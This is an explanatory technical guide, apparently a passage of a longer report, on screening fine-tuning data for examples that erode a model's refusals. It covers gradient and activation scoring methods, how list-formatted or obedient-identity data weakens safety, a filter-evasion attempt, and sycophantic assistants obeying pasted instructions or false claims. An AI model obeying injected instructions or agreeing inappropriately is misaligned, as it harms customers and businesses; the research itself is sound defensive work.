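Removing a fixed share of the data can also delete ordinary examples. When many examples had the same score at the cut-off, the researchers chose among them at random. The judge's filter removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three mathematics collections, and 15.5% of a collection of programming exercises. A random draw from examples that scored 0 would produce such even rates. If that is the explanation, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and most of what the filter deleted was ordinary data. This may be why removing 20% of the data made Llama 3.2 no safer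 than training on all of it. Removing only examples that score above a threshold avoids this problem, because it removes nothing from a clean dataset.

### Specialist subjects and other languages

Legitimate medical questions contain many alarming words. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 64 harmless clinical queries (6.4%), while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

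Results vary much more on law, finance and computing. Kang and colleagues built their test from more than 150 policy documents and had a language model write a safe counterpart to each unsafe example. The table gives the share of unsafe examples that five of the tools each caught.

| Tool | Law | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 74.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
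| WildGuard | 63.8% | 77.1% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.8% | 60.6% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| OpenAI's multimodal moderation service | 4.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 40.0% |

All five did better on cybersecurity than on code. Requests for malware or phishing tend to state their purpose, while insecure or biased code can look like ordinary code.

A high catch rate can also be misleading. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the unsafe legal examples, but its F1 score was only 62.2, below the 66.7 that flagging every example would give on a test set that is half unsafe. Kang and colleagues also report that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version on average, and conclude that size doesn't guarantee better moderation. But the smaller model's F1 scores were all between 46 and 52, about what flipping a coin would produce, so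 the comparison mainly shows how poorly the larger model did.

The Llama Guard model that performed about as well as a coin flip is the same one that blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. ShieldGemma's results are just as inconsistent. It caught nearly all the harmful medical queries but none of the unsafe legal examples, while *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 classifiers on the output of reasoning models, found the ShieldGemma models far more prone to false alarms than to misses. The researchers may have set the models up differently, and their test examples certainly differed. Either way, a published score is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on a new dataset.

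Security writing uses largely the same vocabulary for attack and defence. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners that look for malicious instruction files in coding tools. Scanners that matched security terms flagged harmless documentation far more often than SkillGate's own scanner, which adds a language-model judge and wrongly flagged about 17 of 1,500 harmless files. A competing scanner wrongly flagged only 11 but caught fewer than a quarter as many malicious files as SkillGate, so a low number of false alarms may only mean that a filter rarely flags anything.

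Classifiers can be much less accurate outside English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the Qwen team measured an F1 score for WildGuard of 93.9 in English, 80.6 in Chinese and 17.3 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard's largest model in strict mode scored 92.1 in English, 88.4 in Arabic and an average of 83.9 across 30 less common languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests classifiers on African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, and warns that English results are misleading about safety in languages with little training data. A shop with Portuguese-speaking customers should therefore measure errors on Portuguese examples separately.

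### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 50 of Larkfield's 10,000 examples are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 45 harmful examples and 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 244 flags are right, or about 18%. In general, if π is the share of harmful examples, *r* the share of them that the filter catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

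$$P = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Precision is low because harmful examples are rare. The same filter would have a precision of about 98% and an F1 score of 94 on a test set that is half harmful, but its F1 score on Larkfield's data is 31. *The Entanglement Wall* makes the same point about live traffic, where a filter with a fixed false-alarm rate wrongly blocks more requests as the number of harmless ones grows.

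Deleting all 244 flagged examples would also remove the 199 false alarms. These make up only 2% of Larkfield's harmless data, but they are likely to include a disproportionate number of refusals, safety warnings and careful answers to worrying questions, which help preserve the model's caution.

A more careful judge could then grade the 244 flagged examples. If it recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 5% of the harmless ones as harmful, about 40 harmful and 10 harmless examples stay flagged, and precision rises to about 80%. However, the number of missed harmful examples also rises, from five to about ten. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that the judge is as accurate on the filter's mistakes as on other text, when it may well get the same examples wrong.

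Larkfield could avoid the extra misses by using the judge only to order the queue, not to remove examples from it. A person would first read the 50 or so examples the judge confirmed, then the other 194. At a minute each, all 244 would take about four hours, compared with almost 170 hours for the whole dataset.

The five harmful examples that the filter missed are harder to find because they are among 9,756 unflagged examples. A random sample of 200 would have only about a 10% chance of containing any of them. To measure the catch rate, the shop could add known harmful examples to a copy of the data and count how many the filter flags.

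### Finding harmful examples without labels

Classifiers and judges apply a definition of harm that someone has supplied. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) instead presents a method, SAFT, that looks for structure in the dataset itself. SAFT assumes that an unknown share λ of the examples is harmful and tries to separate them from the rest using the model's activations.

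SAFT runs every example through the model and records an activation, here called an embedding, from one layer. It subtracts the average embedding of the dataset, which leaves a centred embedding *z* for each example. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction *v*₁ along which the embeddings vary most:

$$v_1 = \underset{\|v\|=1}{\arg\max} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \langle z_i, v\rangle^2$$

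The angle brackets stand for the same multiply-and-add comparison as with gradients. An example's score is its squared position along this direction, or the average over the *k* main directions if the screener uses several:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle z_i, v_j\rangle^2$$

SAFT removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the main direction were (0.8, 0.6). An example at (3, 1) has position 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3 along that direction, and its score is the square of its position, 9. An example near the centre, at (0.5, −0.5), scores 0.01. One at (−3, −1) also scores 9, because squaring discards the sign. A high score therefore means an example is unusual along the main direction, and SAFT assumes that harmful examples are the unusual ones.

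To test the method, Choi and colleagues built training sets of 3,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labeled for harm. Between 10% and 30% of each set was harmful. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B on these sets and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers each trained model gave. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

| Harmful share of training data | No filtering | Random removal of the same number | SAFT |
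|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.2% | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 37.6% | 29.1% |
| 30% | 40.9% | 37.5% | 29.6% |

SAFT reduced the rate of harmful answers by 8 to 11 percentage points, though 2 to 3 of those points may come from training on fewer examples. Answers to harmless questions stayed about as similar to the reference answers as before. On 3,000 dialogues from a different dataset, an unknown share of them harmful, SAFT cut the rate of harmful answers from 18.7% to 14.8%, while removing dialogues at random cut it to 16.3%.

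SAFT's detection was much less accurate than these results might suggest. When 900 of the 3,000 examples were harmful, its best setting caught 59% of them, and 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful. It missed about 370 harmful examples and flagged about 450 harmless ones. Even so, the model trained on the examples SAFT kept gave slightly fewer harmful answers (29.6%) than one trained only on examples labelled harmless (32.0%). Choi and colleagues infer that some examples labelled harmless also weaken safety and that SAFT removes them. This fits the findings on ordinary data, but a gap of 2.4 points is modest support.

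The researchers also asked a language model to answer yes or no to whether each example was harmful to use for fine-tuning. This detected harmful examples less well than random selection, and Vicuna rejected most of the dataset. The test used 2023 models and gave them no criteria, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would judge examples using a written policy.

SAFT's main assumption is that harm accounts for much of the variation in a dataset. That is plausible for BeaverTails, a dataset for research on harmful answers, because harmful examples make up at least a tenth of each test set. In Larkfield's data, the main direction of variation would more likely separate recipes from complaints, or English from Portuguese, and 50 harmful examples in 10,000 would barely affect it. Even if SAFT kept the error rates from its 30% test, it would flag about 29 of the 50 harmful examples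 and more than 2,000 harmless ones.

SAFT still needs some labels. Choi and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose the threshold and the number of directions. They took each embedding at the start of the response because this separated harmful from harmless examples better than taking it at the end. Llama 2 and Vicuna compute each activation only from the text up to that point, so the score depends almost entirely on the prompt. SAFT may therefore be unable to distinguish a dangerous question that the assistant answered from one that it refused.

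## How can gradients identify examples that weaken refusals?

Gradient methods are meant to find examples, such as the packing list, that weaken refusals even though their text looks harmless. They give a high score to any example that would change the model's parameters in much the same way as harmful answers would. The screener must be able to read the model's parameters to calculate the scores. The calculation also takes longer than running the same model over the text, because the computer has to work backwards from the output to find how each parameter affected it.

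### Comparing examples with harmful answers and refusals

He and colleagues begin with an approximation. Let ℓ(*z*′) be the loss on a harmful answer *z*′. One small training step on an example *z* lowers this loss by about

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx \eta\; g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

Here θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the step, η is the step size and *g* is the gradient. The larger the product, the more likely the harmful answer becomes after training on *z*.

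Comparing every example with every known harmful answer would take too long, so the researchers use averages. They took ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer, and averaged the gradients to get *g*_harm. They then paired the same requests with refusals to get *g*_safe. The score of an example is

$$\text{score}(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with *g*_harm equal to (1, 0) and *g*_safe equal to (0, 1). An example with gradient (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, because training on it would mostly push the model the way harmful answers do. An example with gradient (0.3, 0.6) scores 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and would push the model more toward refusing. A screener would review the first example before the second.

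He and colleagues found that raw gradients favoured short responses, so they scaled every gradient to the same length. For example, suppose a one-word reply has the gradient (4, 3.2). Its raw score of 0.8 is higher than the first example's 0.7, although it pushes the model almost as strongly toward refusals as toward harmful answers. Scaling both gradients to length 1 changes the scores to 0.16 for the one-word reply and 0.87 for the first example.

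The researchers also found that gradients were more informative when calculated from only the first ten tokens of each response. This fits the evidence that a model's refusals depend heavily on its opening words. But a response that opens with an apology and becomes harmful in its second paragraph could get a low score.

### What the highest-scoring examples did to Llama 2

To test the rule, He and colleagues used keywords to exclude openly harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They then scored the remaining examples and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 with the highest scores. They did the same with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate after training, averaged over five runs.

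| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 66.5% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% | 41.0% |
| Lowest scores | 3.8% | 17.5% | 19.4% |

The selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which produced a rate of 65.8%. The method was less reliable at the bottom of the ranking. In Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than random ones, though the results varied widely between runs.

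Safer examples may also improve the model less. Llama 2 solved 18.4% of a set of test problems before any fine-tuning, 21.0% after training on random GSM8K problems, and 19.2% after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Choosing the lowest-scoring problems over random ones would halve the attack success rate but lose about 70% of the improvement in mathematics. However, accuracy also varied by a point or two between runs.

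These experiments measure how much damage 100 examples do on their own. They don't show how much safer a model becomes when a screener removes those 100 from the full dataset, since many slightly harmful examples could remain.

Subtracting the comparison with refusals was essential. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly by similarity to harmful answers alone, the highest-scoring examples produced an attack success rate of 4.9% and the lowest-scoring ones 47.9%, the reverse of what the ranking was meant to show. They suspect that other features of the examples interfere with the comparison. For example, a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request share a subject and a language, and subtracting one comparison from the other would cancel out much of this overlap.

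The size and topic of the reference set also affect which examples are selected. In a smaller test, using five harmful answers instead of ten cut the attack success rate of the selected examples from 54.8% to 17.1%, little more than random examples produced. With ten answers about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the rate for Alpaca was 40.2%. A screener who relies on one small reference set could therefore miss many of the examples that another set would find.

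Examples selected with one model's scores also weaken refusals in other models, though less strongly. Examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama 2 raised the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B to 43.3%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 48.8% and 34.2%. The selected GSM8K problems did much less damage when each update averaged over 50 examples than when it averaged over 10 or 20, probably because the score measures each example's effect on its own.

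### Lists and mathematics

Of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 45 asked for a list, such as five activities to keep children busy. When hate speech was the reference, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics problems or unit conversions. He et al. then randomly selected 100 list examples and 100 mathematics examples from Alpaca and trained Llama 2 on each set. The attack success rate was 39.4% after training on the lists and 56.3% after training on the mathematics, compared with 13.0% for a random mixture.

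They also rewrote the responses in randomly chosen examples as lists, in some cases just by putting "1." at the start. This raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. The subject matter stayed the same, so the list format itself seems to have weakened Llama 2's refusals. He and colleagues suggest that such training may lead the model to open with "1. The first step is" instead of "I'm sorry, but". If so, the effect depends on how a particular model refuses, which could be why Li and colleagues found that itemised text usually reduced the damage in other models.

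### Estimating the loss of safety directly

Ideally, a screener would know how much safer a model would be without a particular training example. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once for every example. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gradients to estimate the effect from the original model.

They first need a measure of safety that changes smoothly as the parameters change. The attack success rate is unsuitable because each answer simply counts as a refusal or doesn't. They instead give the model a harmful request and compare how strongly it favours two possible first tokens:

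$$S=\text{logit}(\text{"I"})-\text{logit}(\text{"Sure"})$$

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. "I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot", while "Sure" usually begins a compliant answer. When Hu and colleagues trained three models on data that included harmful examples, "Sure" replaced "I" as the usual first token within about 25 updates.

Let Δ(*x*) be the change that training on example *x* would make to the parameters, and let ∇*S* be the direction in which *S* rises fastest. The harmfulness score is then

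$$\text{score}(x)=-\,\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla S$$

Suppose that ∇*S* is (2, −1) and that training on an example would change the two parameters by (−3, 1). The dot product is −7, so training on this example would make the model less inclined to refuse, and the example's score is 7. The approximation assumes small training steps, and its error grows with the number of steps.

This method needs only one harmful request as reference data and no written answers, so a screener doesn't have to collect dangerous text. The researchers scored 500 examples with each of ten requests, and the scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine. However, the examples came from five very different datasets, and the differences between datasets could account for much of that agreement. The correlation might be lower within a single dataset of ordinary examples.

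The score also responded to examples that content filters miss. Conversations that gave the assistant an obedient identity, like those Qi and colleagues wrote, generally scored higher than ordinary chat summaries and instructions. OpenAI's moderation scores did not separate the two groups at all.

Someone who knew about the two chosen tokens might try to evade the filter by starting every harmful response with "I". Hu and colleagues tested this by adding "I can help with this" to their harmful examples. The filter still removed enough of them to keep the trained model's attack success rate at 7%, compared with 100% without filtering.

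The method requires a model that still refuses harmful requests. When the researchers calculated scores with models already trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated harmful from harmless examples. A developer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly should therefore keep a copy of the original for scoring.

### Choosing a cut-off

A score puts examples in order, but it doesn't tell a screener how many to remove. GradShield looks for a suitable cut-off by trial and error:

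1. Train on the whole dataset and test the model's safety. If it passes, keep the model and remove nothing.
2. If it fails, score every example and fit bell curves to the scores. If two curves fit much better than one, place the cut-off between the two groups. Otherwise place it two standard deviations above the average.
3. Train the original model again on the examples below the cut-off, then test both its safety and its performance on the customer's task.
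4. Lower the cut-off if the model is unsafe, or raise it if the model performs poorly, and repeat. If no cut-off works within a set number of rounds, reject the dataset.

Filtering needed one round when harmful examples made up 10% or 30% of the data, and two rounds when they made up 50% or 70%. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training, but each round also adds a full training run. A clean dataset requires almost no extra computation, because the process stops after the first test.

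GradShield is therefore only partly a check before training. A screener could skip the search and use the scores alone, but would then need to choose the cut-off more carefully. If the scores of Larkfield's 10,000 support conversations followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations above the average, so the rule would flag about 230 conversations even if all were harmless. It would be better to send those conversations to a reviewer than to delete them automatically.

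### Learning a ranking from two objectives

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a ranking instead of calculating one from a fixed rule. Each example *z* in the fine-tuning data has an adjustable weight *w*, and a separate collection of safe examples *s* serves as the reference set. The method solves two linked problems:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(w);\,s_j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell(\theta;\,z_i)$$

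The expression on the right describes fine-tuning, which finds the parameters that best fit the weighted data. The expression on the left adjusts the weights so that the resulting model also fits the safe examples. An example loses weight if learning it makes the safe examples harder to fit.

Solving this exactly would require a full training run for every set of weights, so SEAL trains two copies of the model instead. The first copy learns from the safe examples and the weighted data, and the second learns from the weighted data alone. Suppose an example has a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 1.2 in the second. The first copy fits it worse, which suggests that it conflicts with the safe examples, so SEAL lowers the example's weight. If the losses were 0.9 and 1.0, SEAL would raise the weight. At the end, the screener keeps the examples with the highest weights.

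To save memory in their experiments, Shen and colleagues left out the second copy and treated its loss as zero. An example then ranks lower when the remaining copy fits it badly. That could also happen to a difficult but harmless example, such as an unusual legal question.

SEAL's best results come from a fairly easy test. The researchers mixed 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, an instruction dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from Anthropic's conversations. Their reference set was another 112,000 SlimOrca examples. The method could have done well by telling the two sources apart, an ability that would not help a company whose safe and unsafe examples all come from the same support desk.

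When Llama 3 was trained on this mixture after SEAL had removed 20% of it, GPT-4 preferred its answers to harmful requests over those of a model trained on the full mixture in 69.3% of comparisons. When 20% was removed at random, the figure was 56.3%. SEAL's advantage over random selection disappeared when Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the data for another model, Merlinite-7B. Safety improved by 14.5 or 14.2 percentage points with SEAL, depending on which model did the ranking, and by 15.2 points with random selection, so training on much less of the contaminated dataset was evidently enough to protect the model.

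The method hardly helped on harmless data. It improved the average result for Llama 2 by 1.5 percentage points, while random removal improved it by 0.8. Hu and colleagues also tried SEAL on a mixture of 1,000 chat summaries and 100 openly harmful examples, and the attack success rate was 98% with or without it. They used far less data than Shen and colleagues, which may have left SEAL with too little to learn from.

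Learning the ranking is also slow. It took 14 hours with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and 20 hours with a slightly larger one, while ordinary fine-tuning of Merlinite-7B took 16 hours. Every later training run on the same data can reuse the ranking, so learning it makes more sense for a dataset's publisher than for a customer who trains once.

### Scoring a million examples

A full gradient contains one number for each model parameter, so storing one for every example in a large dataset is impractical. *Follow the Gradient* compresses the gradients with a method called SimpleLoRIF. It scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Calculating the compressed gradients took 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors.

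SimpleLoRIF compresses each layer's gradient in two stages. It first combines the numbers at random into a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, in a way that roughly preserves the similarity between gradients. It then approximates the grid with one column *u* and one row *v* whose products come close to the original entries. This leaves 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

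$$s(a,b)=\sum_{\text{layers}}(u_a\cdot u_b)\,(v_a\cdot v_b)$$

Suppose two examples each have a two-by-two grid. The first has *u* = (2, 1) and *v* = (3, −1), so its grid has the rows (6, −2) and (3, −1). The second has *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (1, 1), so its grid has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the grids entry by entry and adding the products gives 6 − 2 = 4. The formula gives the same result, 2 × 2 = 4, without rebuilding either grid.

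The other saving comes from calculating gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up most of a language model. The calculation starts at the output, so it can stop after four blocks. The researchers chose four after testing how well the scores predicted which mathematics problems a model would learn to solve. Predictions were noticeably worse with two blocks and little better with six or eight. The best number for detecting a loss of safety could be different.

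To screen Tulu 3, the researchers compared it with 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels. They grouped these answers into clusters, scored each Tulu 3 example against the cluster it most resembled and removed the highest-scoring 20%, leaving a dataset they call SafeTulu. Unlike He and colleagues, they used the whole text of each example, so harmful material near the end of a response can affect the score.

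They also left out the comparison with refusals, which may have led the filter to remove too many safety examples. It removed 41.0% of those in WildGuardMix and 39.4% of those in WildJailbreak. One was a short refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Such a refusal shares its subject with unsafe answers, and subtracting its similarity to known refusals might have kept it in the dataset. Even so, models trained on SafeTulu resisted jailbreaks better than models trained on data filtered with the rule of He and colleagues.

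### Separating insecure code from secure code

*Follow the Gradient* also reports a harder test, based on emergent misalignment, of whether insecure code and the unrelated misbehaviour that follows training on it have similar gradients. The researchers took versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B already trained on insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly misaligned answers. They then scored the matched insecure and secure code examples by their gradient similarity to those answers.

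They measured the separation by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every insecure example outscores every secure one. Below 0.5, secure examples tend to score higher.

| Model that calculated the scores | Source of the misaligned answers | AUC with the original model | AUC after training on insecure code |
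|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

A screener could not have obtained the impressive figure of 0.865 for Mistral before training. With the original models, which a screener would have, the scores were close to chance. For Mistral, the secure code was slightly more likely to get the higher score.

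To see how large this difference is, suppose that half the examples are insecure, the scores of each group follow bell curves of equal width, and a filter removes the highest-scoring fifth of all examples. With an AUC of 0.865, the filter would remove about 37% of the insecure examples and 3% of the secure ones. With the original Qwen's AUC of 0.552, it would remove about 23% of the insecure examples and 17% of the secure ones, which is little better than removing examples at random.

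Even the scores after training may overstate the link between the code and the misbehaviour. Qwen, and probably Mistral, had trained on these same insecure examples but not on the secure ones. A model's gradients differ between text it has learned and text it hasn't, so some of the separation could come from familiarity.

The scores did not transfer reliably between models either. Mistral separated insecure from secure code almost as well with Qwen's misaligned answers as with its own. But when Qwen used Mistral's answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, meaning the secure example got the higher score about three times out of four. Using a larger model for scoring doesn't reliably help. In the original Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

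The researchers point out that flawed code leads less directly to, say, violent advice than an ordinary example does to a weaker refusal. This could explain why a small, untouched model was good enough to build SafeTulu but can't recognise insecure code. For now, the code result is more useful to a developer who already has a misbehaving model and wants to know which training examples to suspect.

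### What the flagged examples have in common

Gradient scores don't show what in an example produced them, so the researchers compared the examples their filter removed from Tulu 3 with those it kept, separately within each part of the dataset. A relative rate above 1 in the table means the feature was more common among the removed examples.

| Part of Tulu 3 | Feature | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|
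| NuminaMath | Error message from a failed Python run | 1.71 |
| PersonaHub | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 |
| PersonaHub | Modelling with calculus or differential equations | 0.51 |
| CodeAlpaca | General discussion of software architecture | 1.75 |
| CodeAlpaca | Code that could run | 0.89 |
| Persona-based mathematics | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 |
| WildChat | Written in English | 1.46 |
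| Aya | Written in English | 1.73 |

In a typical tool failure, the response contains a failed attempt to run code and an error message, then continues. The filter also tended to remove narrative arithmetic (short stories with a few simple sums) and to keep problems that set up equations first. The researchers suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. They call all these patterns "suggestive rather than established".

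In CodeAlpaca, the filter tended to remove long-winded discussion and keep working code, which is the opposite of what the idea about direct answers predicts. Length alone doesn't explain the filter's choices either, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven largest parts.

The relative rates can also make a feature look more suspicious than it is, because each is relative to only one part of the dataset. The filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, so at 1.71 times that rate it removed about 13% of the examples with error messages. It removed about 15% of the requests to write a Python function. Both figures are below the 20% it removed from the whole dataset.

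The filter was no more likely to remove mathematics in general than other data. It removed 19.4% of the problems based on GSM8K and 17.2% of the persona-based ones. He et al. had found mathematics unusually damaging to Llama 2, so either the danger varies between models or the two methods measure different things.

The results on language are just as hard to interpret. The filter removed English conversations more often than those in other languages, but Hawkins and colleagues found that training on other languages often weakened refusals more. The researchers think the unusually clean data in Tulu 3 might explain this.

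A screener therefore shouldn't automatically delete tool failures or word problems. Developers may want both, since an assistant that uses tools must learn to recover from errors. As a direct test, the researchers propose removing only the NuminaMath examples with Python error messages, training a model on the rest and checking whether its attack success rate falls.

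## What is obedience bias, and why do checks on single examples miss it?

Obedience bias is a pattern of complying or agreeing when the situation calls for a refusal, a correction or a question. Complying with a harmless request is correct: most of Larkfield's customers want a replacement lid or a delivery date, and the assistant should help them without arguing. A dataset can therefore consist almost entirely of agreeable replies and have no obedience bias.

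Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) apply the same principle to sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the assistant endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Their grader is a language model with written rules and worked examples. It first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of religion or values. A customer's statement that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid is unverifiable, and under the rules, such statements are accepted unless they suggest distorted thinking. A claim that copper pans relieve arthritis would probably count as unsupported.

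The grader then places the reply on a scale from 0 to 6. The steps are strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader separately records a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback.

### Forms of obedience bias

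The easiest form to find is a statement that the assistant always obeys, as in Qi and colleagues' obedient-identity conversations. A shop could put "Always do what the customer asks" in its system field with no bad intent. A simple search will find such statements and count automatic openings such as "Yes, of course". The count means little by itself, because that opening is appropriate in a reply to the customer with the cracked lid. The opening becomes a warning sign when it also appears in replies to customers who are mistaken.

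Agreement with a false claim is harder to find because the reply may contain no words of agreement. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the assistant replies that the science is complex and still debated, presenting a settled question as open. An assistant can also accept a false premise by acting on it. If a Larkfield customer asks which dishwasher setting suits a cast-iron pan and the assistant recommends the gentle cycle, it implies that the pan is dishwasher-safe.

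Sometimes the problem is what a dataset lacks. A customer with three open orders writes "Cancel my order", and the assistant cancels the latest one without asking which she meant. One such reply may be a lucky guess. But if the assistant never asks a clarifying question in 10,000 conversations, a model trained on them learns to guess.

An assistant may also accept instructions from someone with no authority to give them. For example, a customer writes that he is the regional manager and wants the staff discount, and the assistant applies it. Or the customer pastes in an email containing an instruction to issue a refund, and the assistant issues it. These replies are polite and efficient, and a reviewer can see the mistake only if they know who may authorize discounts and refunds.

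### How it enters a dataset by accident

Customer-service logs can overstate how often staff should say yes. If Larkfield's staff pass difficult customers to a manager by telephone, the written logs will contain mostly the requests that staff granted. Staff may also make exceptions that an assistant has no authority to make. For example, they may give a loyal customer a refund after the deadline, and the log shows the refund but not the reason.

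A curator may also delete refusals as unhelpful, with some justification. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split safety responses into the refusal statement and the reasons for it, and found that training on stock refusal statements makes models reject harmless requests. Training on the reasons alone reduced these false refusals and rarely made the models less safe. Larkfield could therefore cut "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and keep "The return period ended in March, but the manufacturer's guarantee still covers the motor."

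Deleting the whole response is riskier. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a dataset with about 5% refusals is often enough to teach a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Preserving existing refusals may take fewer examples than teaching new ones. Still, a curator who deletes 500 refusals from 10,000 examples shrinks the dataset by only 5% but may remove nearly every example of the assistant declining.

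Filtering by satisfaction ratings could have a similar effect. A customer who learns that her warranty has expired may give one star to an accurate reply, so a shop that trains only on five-star conversations would exclude that reply from its training data.

Synthetic data carries the habits of the model that wrote it, often called the teacher. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the choice of teacher can make a trained model more sycophantic even when the data is unrelated to sycophancy. The researchers measure sycophancy by asking a model factual multiple-choice questions, objecting to its answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counting how often it abandons a correct answer.

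Teacher models differ greatly in how often they agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt an assistant into agreeing and sent them to 14 models. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real customers send fewer messages like these, so the rates in ordinary synthetic data should be lower. A shop can run a similar test before it chooses a teacher.

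The criteria for selecting synthetic replies can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for appealing values that lead a language-model judge to favour sycophantic replies, and chose 20, including supportiveness, customer focus and user compliance. Claude Opus then wrote two sets of grading criteria for each value, one promoting it and one promoting its opposite. Claude's instructions didn't mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

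The researchers used each set of criteria to reward a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria promoted the values and 36.9% when they promoted the opposites. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, at 6.0 percentage points. These effects are modest, and the values were chosen to produce them; 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment also used rewards, whereas fine-tuning on selected replies trains a model to imitate them. Still, the experiment shows that a reasonable-sounding instruction such as "prefer supportive replies" can favour agreement without anyone intending it.

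*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found a similar risk in training for a friendlier tone, which also made models more sycophantic. The effect on refusals depended on the model. On a set of medical questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 633 refusals before this training, 50 after training for warmth, and 710 after training for coldness. Mistral-small's refusals rose from 60 to 91 after training for warmth.

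### Two datasets that look alike

Two hypothetical datasets each contain 1,000 customer dialogues. In 900 of the dialogues in each dataset, the customer makes a reasonable request and the assistant complies. The other 100 call for a correction or a refusal.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with reasonable requests | 900 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Goes along when it should correct or refuse | 20 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
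| Overall compliance | 92% | 99.5% |
| Compliance in the cases that matter | 20% | 95% |

Overall compliance differs by only 7.5 percentage points because it mixes two rates. If *q* is the share of dialogues that call for resistance, *c*₁ the compliance rate in those dialogues and *c*₀ the rate in all the others, then

$$\text{overall compliance}=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1$$

The conditional compliance rate, *c*₁, is the rate that reveals obedience bias. When *q* is 0.1, a 75-point difference in *c*₁ shrinks to 7.5 points.

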